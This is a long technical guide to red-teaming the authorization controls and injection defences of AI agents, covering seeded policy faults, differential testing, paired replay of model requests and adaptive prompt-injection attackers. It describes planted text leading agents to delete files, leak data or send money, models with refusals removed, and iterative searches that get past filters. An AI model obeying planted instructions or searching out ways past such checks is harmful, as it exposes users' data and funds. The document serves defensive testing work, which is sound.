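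Their experiment also shows why it isn't enough to check that the tests trigger every rule. On one sample policy, 50 random requests triggered all the rules but killed only 32 of 64 mutants. Two of those requests together triggered every rule and killed only 20. A request can trigger a rule even when its result doesn't depend on the part that is broken. The scores may somewhat understate how well the tests find faults, because the totals include equivalent mutants that the researchers' tool could not identify.

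An independent team can introduce faults without the vendor's source code by editing the policy file in a staging copy, one rule at a time, and rerunning the scripted requests after each edit. With the source code, it can also disable checks inside the enforcement layer.

### Scoring 16 removed checks

Liu did this with HCP by removing 16 checks one at a time and running all 43 scripted cases against each weakened version. Liu made each removal in a disposable copy of the source code, and the run stopped if the edit did not match the code exactly. Stopping the run is a precaution worth copying, because an edit that silently fails to apply leaves the control working, and the testers will then blame their tests for missing a fault that wasn't there.

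Nine of the 16 removals let at least one of the 18 attacks succeed. Removing the check that matches a call to a grant had the largest effect, with six new successes. The other seven removals produced none. For six of these, Liu had separate targeted cases that did expose the fault. The last removal switched off the audit log, which changes the evidence but not the effects. The mutation score therefore depends on what the team counts as noticing a fault:

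| What counts as noticing | Removals noticed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 18 attacks newly succeeds | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| As above, or a targeted case gives a different result | 15 of 16 | 94% |
| As above, or required audit records are missing | 16 of 16 | 100% |

Used on its own, the set of attacks that gave HCP a perfect score would therefore also have produced zero successful attacks against seven versions with a check missing. One of the untested checks works out which file a call would really touch. The targeted case for that check was an authorized read with a conflicting hint from the caller about the resource. With the check disabled, the runtime relied on the hint and allowed an unauthorized read.

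Removing the approval check did not allow any new attack to succeed, but it made three attacks inconclusive, because their set-up required the runtime to request an approval and it no longer did. A tester who counted inconclusive runs as prevented would have scored this runtime 18 out of 18. One legitimate workflow also stopped working, so a team that compared all the results, and not only the attacks, would have seen a sign of the fault. The targeted case confirmed that a write with a valid grant now ran without anyone's approval.

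Tests can also miss a removed check because another check catches the same attack. That overlap is useful in a deployed system, but it means the test doesn't isolate the check it was supposed to test. The remedy is to write a case that satisfies every other condition, like the expired handle that Liu presents on behalf of its rightful owner.

Even a score of 100% means only that the tests detect these 16 faults. Liu knew which checks existed when designing the targeted cases, and removing a whole check is about the crudest fault possible. Real mistakes are often smaller. In another of Liu's experiments, a rule that ignored capitalization in an identity field could admit a different recipient. A team should therefore add some partial faults, such as an expiry time in the wrong time zone or a path comparison that ignores case, and keep a few hidden from the people writing the tests.

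### Permissions that nobody asked for

Tests most easily miss faults that make a policy allow too much. Users complain when a policy wrongly refuses something, but Shen points out that when it wrongly allows something, the system behaves normally and nobody has a reason to look. Capital One discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the initial misconfiguration.

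Test suites can share this blind spot. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into an access policy and then checks the result. To test the checks, its developers introduced eight types of fault into policies from four sets of requirements, usually creating 30 faulty versions per type for each set. In the two sets that still used the original checks, the system missed every added permission. It had derived its tests from the sentences in the requirements, and no sentence describes a permission that shouldn't exist.

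The developers then required every permission to carry a reference to the sentence that justified it, and detection rose from 0% to 100%. The rule is sensible, but the 100% figure overstates how well it works. The seeded permissions had empty references by design, so a check for empty references was bound to find them. The same check would miss a permission based on a misread sentence, because that permission has a reference. The system had itself misread a sentence about editing patients' demographic information and given medical staff the right to edit patients' identification numbers. A different check caught the mistake, because another rule happened to forbid the same edit.

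An independent team should use the script to test whether each requirement holds. It should also go through the grants in the live policy and ask the owner which requirement each one serves.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh found a similar weakness in tests that run real agents. They produced 1,084 mutants of ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and ran four sets of test prompts on them. One set imitated a developer's quick checks, another imitated the usual tests of whether agents complete their tasks, and a third was a random sample. The fourth had a prompt for every agent, tool, handoff and restriction, including prompts that asked an agent to call a tool it wasn't allowed to use.

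Some mutants let an agent make a call that the original workflow forbade. The quick checks caught 56% of these, the task-completion tests 50% and the random sample 40%. The fourth set caught 100%, but only because the study counted a mutant as detectable if some prompt in that set could expose it, so this score is less informative than the gap between the suites.

Deleted restrictions were even harder to notice, and the three ordinary suites detected between 19% and 28% of them. In these workflows, agents still needed a separate permission to use the tool, so deleting a restriction changed their behaviour very little. The fault would become dangerous only if somebody later added that permission.

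The study also supports starting with a script. Of 126 mutants that turned a forbidden tool into a permitted one, 10 never counted as a safety failure, even under prompts that asked for the forbidden call, because the model did not make that call in most of its runs. A scripted call would have reached the tool every time and taken far less computation. The experiment took 29,601 agent runs. The checks in *Text2NGAC* took about 18 seconds per set of requirements and used no model.

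### Comparing two policy engines

Seeded faults show whether tests can detect known mistakes. In differential testing, testers look for unknown mistakes by giving the same input to two independent implementations and investigating any disagreement. They don't have to label the inputs in advance, so they can use millions.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon Web Services tested Cedar, its open-source language for authorization policies. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. The production engine makes these decisions in 4,877 lines of Rust code. The developers also wrote a simpler, 897-line version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved, for example, that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides any "permit" rule. For six hours every day, a program generates policies, data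 and requests and compares the two engines' results.

Comparing the engines revealed 10 bugs, and random tests of the production code's own properties revealed another 11. The developers found four more while writing the proofs. In one case, the production engine accepted internet addresses written with octal numbers and the simpler engine did not, a difference that could make a rule about addresses match the wrong machine. The simpler engine was sometimes the faulty one, as when it rejected a valid short form of an address, so a person has to work out which engine is wrong when the two disagree.

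The main difficulty is generating useful inputs. If a program generates policies, data and requests independently, the policies mostly refer to things that don't exist, and the test exercises little except error messages. The Cedar developers therefore generate a description of the data first and make everything else conform to it. Their tests executed every line of the code, but 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were still just "true" or "false". A newer generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

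Testing on this scale still missed some bugs. It missed one in the production engine's "in" operator, which determines whether a user belongs to a group, because the generator never produced an input that triggered the fault. It missed others because they were in functions that the tests never called. A red team that uses differential testing should report which inputs its generator can't produce, just as an inventory of routes lists the routes it doesn't cover.

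Two engines can also agree on a bad result. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error when evaluated, for instance because it refers to a resource's "pwner" instead of its "owner". If that misspelling is in a "forbid" rule, the rule blocks nothing, and both engines will correctly allow a request it was meant to block. The gateway agentgateway has the same weakness in its deny rules. Cedar's validator can catch such misspellings before anyone deploys the policy, and a scripted request that the rule should forbid would also catch them.

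A small team can apply the idea without a proof language. One person writes a short program that decides requests according to the owner's written statement, without looking at the policy file. The team then runs all 1,080 combinations from the earlier example through both the program and the real decision point, and takes every disagreement to the owner. Some disagreements will come from bugs in the short program, and others from ambiguities in the owner's statement, which are worth finding before an attacker does.

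### A perfect score on a matching catalogue

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested a system that authorizes agents' tool calls in the context of a task. They used 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. They implemented the policy as logical rules, as ordinary code and as instructions to a language model, and all three versions classified every scenario correctly.

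The explanation is in the paper, which describes the catalogue as small and "co-designed with the policy rules". The same people decided what the rules should catch and what the scenarios should contain. If they overlooked a type of misuse, it will be missing from both, and the score will still be 20 out of 20. The result does show that the three implementations follow their specification.

They also weakened two of the versions, which amounts to a small experiment with seeded faults:

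| Version | Correct | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code, complete | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary code without the rules on combining steps | 16 of 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary code, simplified further | 12 of 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Language model, complete instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model without the explicit rules | 15 of 20 | 1 | 4 |

These figures make the perfect score more informative because they show that scenarios fail when important rules are removed. Without the rules on combining steps, the ordinary code still got every single-call scenario right but missed half of the multi-step ones. In one multi-step workflow, the agent retrieves records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool is acceptable by itself, but together they can carry private records out of the organization. Liu's script leaked a note through the same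 gap, using two permitted calls, and a catalogue of single calls only would have missed it here as well.

In a second experiment in the paper, the system had to decide which of 16 tools to admit. Eight were malicious variants of real open-source tools. Each version's best result was 14 correct decisions. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but this result is another reason not to expect 20 out of 20 on scenarios that someone else has written.

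Ravindran and Deochake recommend mutation tests and independently written scenarios for future work. Independent scenarios are easy to arrange, because someone who has not seen the rules can write them from the owner's statement of what each task needs.

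## Testing with a live model: the request and its execution

Scripted tests do not show which calls an agent would make after reading a doctored file, or how it would react to a refusal. Testing this requires a live model, and the team then has to work out which results come from the model's behaviour and which from the policy.

The team can't tell from a single attack success rate whether the model or the policy protected report.txt, because the file survives both when the model ignores the planted sentence and when the policy denies the deletion. So the team has to record each step of a run separately.

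### Six events to record

| Event | What happens in the report.txt test | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The planted sentence reaches the model | The text as the model received it |
| Out-of-scope request | The model proposes to delete the file | The proposed call, with its arguments, before the enforcement point |
| Denial | The policy refuses the call | The decision point's answer |
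| Execution | The file service carries out the deletion | The service's ledger |
| Lasting effect | The file is gone | The stored state, before and after |
| Recovery | After a denial, the agent goes back to the summary | The agent's later calls and its final answer |

Testers need to record separately whether the agent saw the attack, because a test can fail to deliver it without anyone noticing. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark whose software planted the attack text only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. The field didn't match for 39 of the 43 attacks, so the agent never saw the text. The software raised no error and counted each of these runs as an attack.

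The same benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of the arguments passed to it. An agent that ran the user's own database query could therefore count as compromised. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by their arguments, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

A request can also execute without changing the service's stored state. In one of Hagverdiyev's scenarios, the user asks about inventory.csv, and the planted text contains a request for the contents of payroll.csv. With broad credentials, the service returned the payroll file, and its stored state did not change. A team that only compared the state before and after would have missed the disclosure.

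### Compromise and harmful execution

Hagverdiyev defines a request q as an action, a resource and arguments. For a task t, the set I_t contains what the task authorizes, and p is the policy in force.

```
C(q, t)    = 1 if q is outside I_t, otherwise 0
H(q, p, t) = C(q, t) × (1 if the service executes q under p, otherwise 0)
```

C is compromise and H is harmful execution. The policy appears only in H, so for a given request it can change whether harm occurs but not whether the model has been compromised.

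The word "compromise" is a little misleading, because C doesn't require an attacker. One model in the experiment caused a harmful execution before it had read any planted text, and another in a run that contained none. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) found that a weak model, with 1.5 billion parameters, broke the rules in 40% of attack-free runs when nothing restrained it. Teams therefore need runs without an attack to see how many out-of-scope requests occur anyway.

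In practice, the experiment checks only the action and the resource against I_t, so an email to the right person with false contents would count as authorized.

### Paired replay, step by step

Suppose a team compares two policies by running the agent once under each. The model might request a deletion in one run and a harmless read in the other. The results would differ even if the policies were identical.

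Paired replay avoids this by taking one request from the model and submitting it to every policy. Hagverdiyev's procedure works as follows:

1. Give the model the user's task and the list of tools, but not the planted text. The model chooses a call to fetch the content, such as reading report.txt.
2. Submit that call under every policy. Continue only if it is in scope, succeeds, and returns the same content each time.
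3. Show the model the content, including the planted text, and take its next request once.
4. Convert the request to a standard form, then freeze the action, resource and arguments.
5. For each policy, reset the service, repeat the earlier steps to reach the same state, and submit the frozen request.
6. Record the policy's decision, the service's response, and the state before and after.
7. If a policy denies the request, show the model the denial and let it make one more decision.

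The pairing ends at step 6. A denial gives the model something new to read, so its next decision belongs to that policy alone.

The experiment compared four policies:

- A broad token, valid for the user and the task, with no limit on actions or resources.
- A scoped token, which also lists the permitted actions and resources.
- A scoped token tied to its sender, who must prove possession of a private key. A thief with only the token can't use it.
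- Open Policy Agent, a separate policy engine, which checks the request against the same scope.

Paired replay suits an authorization policy better than a gateway, because it assumes that the control does not influence the request. A gateway that hides the deletion tool works by changing what the model requests, so replaying a fixed request would remove the effect the team wants to measure.

### What five small models requested

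Hagverdiyev tested 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. The attacks were designed to destroy data, disclose it, cause an external side effect or gain more authority. Each scenario ran ten times on each of five local models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Seven runs never reached the planted text and 19 produced invalid answers, which left 6,374 decisions.

| Model | Valid decisions | Out-of-scope requests | Executed with the broad token | Failed with the broad token | Executed under each scoped policy |
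|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 (49.7%) | 454 (35.5%) | 182 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 (40.8%) | 484 (37.8%) | 38 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 (49.6%) | 465 (36.7%) | 164 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 (12.1%) | 133 (10.4%) | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 (8.9%) | 113 (8.9%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 6,374 | 2,054 (32.2%) | 1,649 (25.9%) | 405 | 0 |

In the run of the report.txt example, Gemma read the file, requested its deletion and gave the planted instruction as its reason. The service deleted the file under the broad token and refused under the other three policies. The scoped policies also allowed all 2,463 permitted tool requests that the models made after reading planted text, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

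### The 405 requests that failed anyway

Scoping denied 2,054 out-of-scope requests, but 405 of them did no harm with the broad token either, so not every denial prevented a harmful execution. In one case, the user asked Llama 3.1 to list events in the calendar "project", and the model requested "project-1". With the broad token, the service looked for that calendar and couldn't find it. The scoped policies denied the request before the service looked.

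Those denials were correct, but they did not prevent any harmful executions in the test. Scoping therefore prevented 1,649 harmful executions, which the larger figure overstates by about a quarter. The overstatement would be 40% for Gemma and zero for Qwen3. A team can make this correction only if it submits the same requests to a policy that doesn't restrict them.

The failed requests also affect how the models compare. Llama 3.1 caused the most harmful executions, but Gemma and Llama 3.2 each made over 100 more out-of-scope requests than Llama 3.1 and got more of them wrong. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, similarly notes that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even after an injection has worked. A more competent model that was as easily misled would do more damage.

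### What the zeros show

The zeros are evidence that the scoped policies were enforced correctly, but not that they were adequate. The experiment used the same list of permitted actions to label requests and to write the policies, so a policy that enforced the list correctly had to score zero. Hagverdiyev points out that this result was expected. The true failure rate could also be small rather than zero.

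The three scoped policies also scored the same, because nobody in these runs stole a token. Separate scripted tests covered that threat, and the sender-tied token passed all eight. A team that looked only at the live runs might conclude that the extra protection was useless.

Results after a denial varied more. Qwen3 continued safely in all 113 cases under every scoped policy, but Mistral did so in only 83 of 154 with the ordinary scoped token. No model caused a harmful execution at this stage. However, making no further call counted as continuing safely. Gemma did this after every denial in the report.txt run, and nobody checked whether the user got a summary.

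The team shouldn't use only a few runs to compare how well the model recovers from denials under each policy. In the calendar run, for example, Llama 3.1 repeated the forbidden request after the ordinary scoped token's denial but listed the correct calendar after the denials from the other two policies. The model's response to each denial was a separate sample, so chance alone could explain the difference.

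### What fresh sampling measures

The usual alternative is fresh sampling, which reruns the agent from the start under each policy. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested an authorization layer this way on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded in 33.23% of runs without the layer and in none with it. With the older GPT-4o, the rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09%.

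These figures estimate how the whole system behaves, which an owner needs to know when deciding whether to deploy it. They include the effects of whatever follows a denial, such as a second attempt or an abandoned task. But they don't measure how often the model made a harmful request, because the success rate counts only attacks that the tools carried out. The layer also adds a list of permitted purposes to the tool descriptions that the model reads. This may change the model's requests, so denials may not account for all of the improvement.

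Fresh sampling can still separate the two events if the team records both. Aljumaily and colleagues did so in 156 attack runs for each defence. With Qwen2.5-7B they found:

| Defence | Model proposed the attacker's call | Attacker's goal executed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 55% | 55% |
| Marking of untrusted text, plus an attack detector | 0% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 88% | 67% |
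| Simple checks on arguments | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 81% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 84% | 8% |
| Task-tied permissions, marking and detector together | 0% | 0% |

The warning acts on the model, so both the proposal rate and the execution rate fall. The four checks outside the model reduce executions but leave the proposal rate roughly unchanged. It ranges from 81% to 88% across those checks, and the variation is probably mostly chance. Variation of that size matters little next to a drop from 86% to 8%, but it could easily hide a difference of a few points between two similar policies.

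Random variation was larger still in a small extension by Hagverdiyev, which used six AgentDojo tasks and one model. With the broad token, attacks succeeded in 7 of 12 runs in the paired part and 4 of 12 in the freshly sampled part. These are too few runs to tell which method is better. The planted text also reached the model in only 15 of the 24 broad-token runs and 17 of the 24 scoped ones. In one task, a refund, it never reached the model.

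### Why pairing brought no statistical gain

One might expect pairing to give more precise estimates, since it removes a source of random variation. In the main experiment it didn't. Let X be 1 if a request leads to harm with the broad token, and let Y be the same for a scoped policy. The variance of the difference is

```
Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)
```

Fresh samples are independent, so their covariance is zero. Pairing helps when the covariance is positive, which happens when requests that do harm under one policy tend to do harm under the other. But here Y was always zero, so its variance and its covariance with X were also zero, and both methods give Var(X). When Hagverdiyev simulated 10,000 evaluations from the saved decisions, with one request per scenario, the average errors of the two methods differed by less than 0.02 percentage points.

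Pairing should help more when both policies allow some requests. Suppose one policy allows half of all requests and another allows 40%, all of which the first would also allow. With fresh samples, the variance is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. With pairing, the covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the variance falls to 0.09. Fresh sampling would need more than five times as many requests for the same precision.

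Even without that gain, pairing shows what each policy would have done with this particular request, which more fresh samples can't show. It also saves model calls, because one decision is enough to test all four policies.

### Liu's experiment and the undefined interception rate

These tests require the model to make harmful requests, and newer models often don't. Liu ran 24 AgentDojo tasks with two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each task ran with no execution control, with Liu's own runtime (HCP), and with the separate gateway and access list. The last two setups had perfect scores in the scripted tests. Some sessions had no attack. In others, the planted text either presented the attacker's goal as an unfinished step of the user's task or replaced a document that the agent would read.

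To label calls that never ran, Liu's scoring program applied each call to a separate copy of the environment and checked whether the attacker's goal would then be met. If so, the call counted as an attempt, even if the policy had denied it.

The planted text reached GPT in 141 of 144 sessions, and GPT made no attempt in any of them. The interception rate is the number of blocked attempts divided by the number of attempts, so here it is 0/0, which is undefined. The attack sessions with this model therefore don't show whether the controls can stop an attack.

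With no control, DeepSeek carried out four attacks: it sent money to the attacker, posted a secret on a web page, removed a user from a workspace and sent a colleague a phishing link. The gateway blocked all seven attack calls it received, and HCP blocked all three that it received. DeepSeek completed only 128 of its planned 216 sessions, and the results changed on only three tasks, so the drop in the attack rate was not statistically significant. The ten blocked calls are better evidence that the controls work, though the sample is small.

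### Strict grants and legitimate work

In the same experiment, Liu allowed every read but permitted writes only if they matched the benchmark's reference solution on certain fields. Under these strict grants, the two controls denied 40 calls that had nothing to do with an attack. Two used a tool that the reference solution didn't use. The others differed from it in a date or time (15), a channel name (10), a title (8) or a city and postal code (5).

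In 13 sessions the agent failed a task that it had completed in the matching session without a control. In the runs without planted text, GPT completed 19 of 24 tasks with no control, 17 under HCP and 16 under the gateway. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The 40 denials were not necessarily all false denials. A user might well accept a different title for a meeting, but nearly all the refused writes in Liu's comparison, which also covered a follow-up experiment, differed in substance from the reference. Looser rules for dates, cities and capital letters would not have changed any decision, and approving everything would have let some of the blocked attacks succeed. Someone who knows what each user wanted would have to judge the remaining cases.

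*aiAuthZ* reports a clearer false denial. It used a list of known payees to protect payments, and the list blocked all seven calls directed at the attacker but also a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The completion rate for attack-free tasks fell from 100% to 80%, although the attack success rate had been zero even without the gateway.

### Other controls that nobody tested

Published results often report 0% attack success even when the model attempted no attack, which leaves the gateway's block rate undefined. *aiAuthZ* reports that its gateway reduced attack success to 0% for all 15 models in its main test, but one of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, made no dangerous call in any of the eight scenarios, so the gateway had nothing to block. Another table in the paper is clearer because it lists attempts and blocks separately and enters "n/a" for the four of 11 cases in which none of six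 models tried the attack.

The layered defence in the Qwen2.5-7B table, which combines task-tied permissions with a detector, has a similar problem. It scores zero on both measures, but the model proposed no attacks, so the permissions were never tested. The row above is more informative because it shows the same permissions letting 8% of attacks through.

A policy can also receive many requests without any of them revealing its weakness. Aljumaily and colleagues saw almost no difference between simple and hardened checks on arguments when they tested with live models, because the models hadn't disguised their arguments. When they submitted 33 working variants of the attacks directly, the simple checks admitted 18 and the hardened ones 6.

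When a model makes no requests, the reason may be the attack more than the model. Shaw found that Llama 3.1 8B read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it, whereas in Hagverdiyev's experiment the same model made an out-of-scope request 41% of the time. The two experiments used different attacks, tasks and software around the model. A model may also make no requests because it cannot call tools. One of Shaw's models failed all ten trivial tool tasks, and Shaw rightly classed its security as unmeasurable.

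### Making sure the policy receives a harmful request

If the deployed model makes few or no harmful requests, the team has to produce them some other way, and every method makes the test somewhat less realistic.

The simplest test is to submit recorded calls to the policy. A team could use the 2,054 out-of-scope requests from the paired experiment to test another policy that protects the same tools, without running a model. Recorded calls don't show what the agent would do after a different decision. Liu replayed 655 recorded sessions under a rule that approved everything. The rule changed a decision in 110 of them, and because of this limit, Liu stopped each of those replays after the changed call. Four of those calls completed an attack.

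A team can also use an older or weaker model. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported agent accidents and attacks in 108 offline tests. In 51 of these, none of the five current models caused harm. Older or weaker models then reproduced the harm in 23 of the 51 with no change to the test, including a $441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet. Those 23 tests had therefore worked, and the current models had avoided the mistake. However, weaker models also write worse calls, as the 405 failures showed.

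Wang and colleagues also check in advance that harm is possible. A script that acts recklessly must cause the harm in the rebuilt incident but not in a matching version without the hazard, and a careful script must cause none. They then instruct a model to be reckless and see whether it causes the harm too. Policy testers can use the same check by running the reckless script once with the policy switched off, much as Hagverdiyev tried every attack action beforehand. How often a model misbehaves when told to be reckless does not show how often it would misbehave unprompted.

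Another option is to force the model to choose a tool, which guarantees a call in every run, though not a harmful one. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), a study of tool access, did this. Even when the prompt listed the authorized tools and forbade the rest, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose an unauthorized one 11.5% of the time. That rate may be higher than in normal use, because a model forced to choose a tool can't decline in words.

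Some testers use "abliterated" models, whose weights have been altered to remove refusals. An engineer at Red Hat chose one after Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt. The altered model refused none. With no controls in place, attacks on stored credentials succeeded between 50% and 67% of the time, depending on the type. After the engineer moved the tools to a separate container that held no credentials, none of these attacks succeeded.

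Even a fully cooperative model therefore failed in a third to a half of the attempts when no protections were in place, so this method needs an unprotected baseline as well. The alteration can also weaken a model's reasoning and make it invent things more often, so it may miss a route that a capable model would find. The attacks in this test were also direct prompts, and a model that never refuses its user won't necessarily obey an instruction planted in a file.

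The most extreme method is to replace the model with a program that always obeys the attacker. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, such a program tried every attack in their library in every available form. The task-tied permissions let an unauthorized action through in 23.1% of episodes, but no severe action, such as changing an industrial setting. The attacks that succeeded misused permitted actions, for example by writing a false report. This test measures the worst case for that library of attacks, but not how often a real model would obey. Elsewhere in their simulation, the researchers had assumed that obedience rises steadily with the strength of the attack, but when they measured a real model, it obeyed half the time at one level and 4% of the time at the next.

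The results of the two kinds of test can be multiplied only if the recorded calls resemble those the deployed model would make. For example, if the deployed model makes a harmful request in 2% of attacked runs, and the policy allows 5% of recorded calls, the product is one harmful execution in 1,000 attacked runs. But a model that rarely follows planted text may do so only when the request looks like part of its task, and those could be the requests the policy is most likely to allow.

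## Testing against an attacker who adapts

Nearly all the tests described so far used fixed attacks written in advance. A real attacker who sees that report.txt is still there can reword the planted sentence and try again. An adaptive attacker observes how the deployed defence responds and revises the attack.

### Why a fixed attack set wears out

A fixed set of attacks is most informative before the defenders have seen it. Afterwards, a vendor can train a filter on those attacks or adjust the filter's threshold until they all fail. The filter's score then mostly measures how well it recognizes those particular texts.

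Adding more attacks to the training data may not help much. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on fixed attacks plus new ones from an automated attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on two templates. After training, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An attacker that searched for weaknesses still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 57.5%.

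Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that adaptive attackers can defeat many published defences that do well against fixed attacks.

### What an adaptive test must specify

The result of an adaptive test means little unless readers know how hard the attacker tried. Testers should report what the attacker knew, what feedback it received, how many attempts and how much computing power it had, and when it stopped. The number of attempts matters because a real attacker may need only one success.

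*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies all five. The benchmark uses a language model to write and revise indirect prompt injections against an agent and any defence the agent has.

| To specify | AutoDojo's main setting |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The attacker knows the general families of defence, but not which one the agent uses. It sees the document that will carry the planted text, but not the user's request. |
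| Feedback | The number of user tasks in which the attack succeeded, with no reasons for the failures |
| Attempts | Six rounds for each attack goal, with one new text per round |
| Compute | Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the texts. Nobody trains an attack model, and the attacker has no access to the target model's weights. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after six rounds and keep the best new text |

In each round, the attacking model reads a ranked list of earlier texts and their scores and analyzes why some scored higher. It then writes a new text, usually by changing one element of a good one or by combining two. The benchmark plants that text, runs the defended agent on every user task that reads the document, and adds the number of successes to the list. The list starts with attacks from earlier research.

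The results depend on the attack settings, such as the number of rounds. Ma and colleagues varied these settings against GPT-4o mini protected by PIGuard, a filter that deletes sentences resembling injected instructions. Attacks succeeded in 26.0% of cases after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. On the travel tasks, most of the increase came after the sixth round, so a team that stopped there would have underestimated the risk.

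The attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when it also learned why each text had failed and how the filter had scored it. The attacking model concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent ignored. A team therefore shouldn't assume that the best-informed attacker is the most dangerous.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same cases

The main comparison covers 389 attack cases in AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel tasks. The fixed attack is one of the benchmark's own. These are the results for GPT-4o mini with some of the ten defences:

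| Defence | How it works | Legitimate tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Plans the agent's steps; a model judges departures | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
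| Progent | Checks calls against rules that a model derives from the task | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Checks where sensitive arguments came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone and checks where arguments came from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard and CaMeL look equally good against the fixed attack. CaMeL does better when the attacker adapts, although its perfect score came with by far the lowest completion rate.

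In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one because AutoDojo's stopping rule makes it return a new text even if one of the starting attacks worked better. A real attacker would use the better one, so a team estimating the risk should take the higher result for each attack goal. Ma and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

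A model that resists attacks can make any defence look good, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases (1 of 389). Every defence tested on this model also had a fixed-attack success rate close to zero, whether or not it contributed anything. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks did little better, succeeding in 1.8% of cases with no defence. As in the live-model tests of policies, comparing defences requires a model that is easier to mislead.

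DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much stronger model than GPT-4o mini, also resisted the fixed attack fairly well without a defence, with an attack success rate below 10%. Adding PIGuard reduced this to zero but cut completed legitimate tasks by more than a third, from 89.5% to 54.4%. With PIGuard still in place, AutoDojo raised the attack success rate to 8.2%, which was higher than the fixed attack had achieved with no defence. PIGuard's protection therefore worked mostly against one known attack text.

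### When the two rates come from different cases

He and colleagues report a larger gap. They tested seven defences and found that fixed attacks had low success rates against some of them, including PIGuard, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against these same defences. On one of their two models, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks.

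However, the two rates weren't measured on the same cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much. He and colleagues chose those 40 because at least one simple attack had already worked on each when the model had no defence.

This selection can create a gap even if the attacker doesn't adapt. Suppose a fixed attack succeeds in 42 of 420 cases, or 10%. If a team picks 40 of those 42 cases and runs the same attack again, the attack's success rate will be 100%.

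Selection probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. A defence that lets through only 2% of the fixed attacks fails in about 8 of the 420 cases, so at most 8 of the 40 selected cases can be ones it had already failed. A 50% adaptive rate means 20 failures among those 40, so at least 12 must be new.

The study is therefore good evidence that adaptive attacks can defeat these defences, but it doesn't reliably show how much more often they succeed than fixed attacks. Reporting the fixed-attack rate on the 40 selected cases too would fix this with little extra work. AutoDojo's smaller increase for PIGuard, from 0% to 28%, is easier to interpret because both attacks ran on the same 389 cases.

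### A search that finds nothing

An adaptive attack can also fail because its search didn't work. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist injected instructions. On AgentDojo, this training reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on one model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, a program that trains a model to write better injections by rewarding it when an attack succeeds.

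For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero. This kind of training compares attempts that earned more with attempts that earned less, so if every attempt earns zero, the attacking model has nothing to learn from and ends up about as weak as it began.

Dhouib and colleagues were right not to present these runs as a success for their defence. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

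PISmith does work in other settings. Ma and colleagues ran it against GPT-4o mini with a smaller budget than its developers use, and it still matched AutoDojo's 4.4% success rate against ROPE. With the full budget, it did substantially better against nearly every defence. A 0% success rate from such a program can therefore reflect the budget, the starting point or the tasks as much as the strength of the defence.

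A team can check its attack search by running it against a target it knows is breakable, such as the same agent with the filter switched off or a copy of the policy with a deliberately added fault. If the search fails there too, its failure against the real control is inconclusive. Success there makes a failure against the real control stronger evidence that the control holds, but only against that search method and budget.

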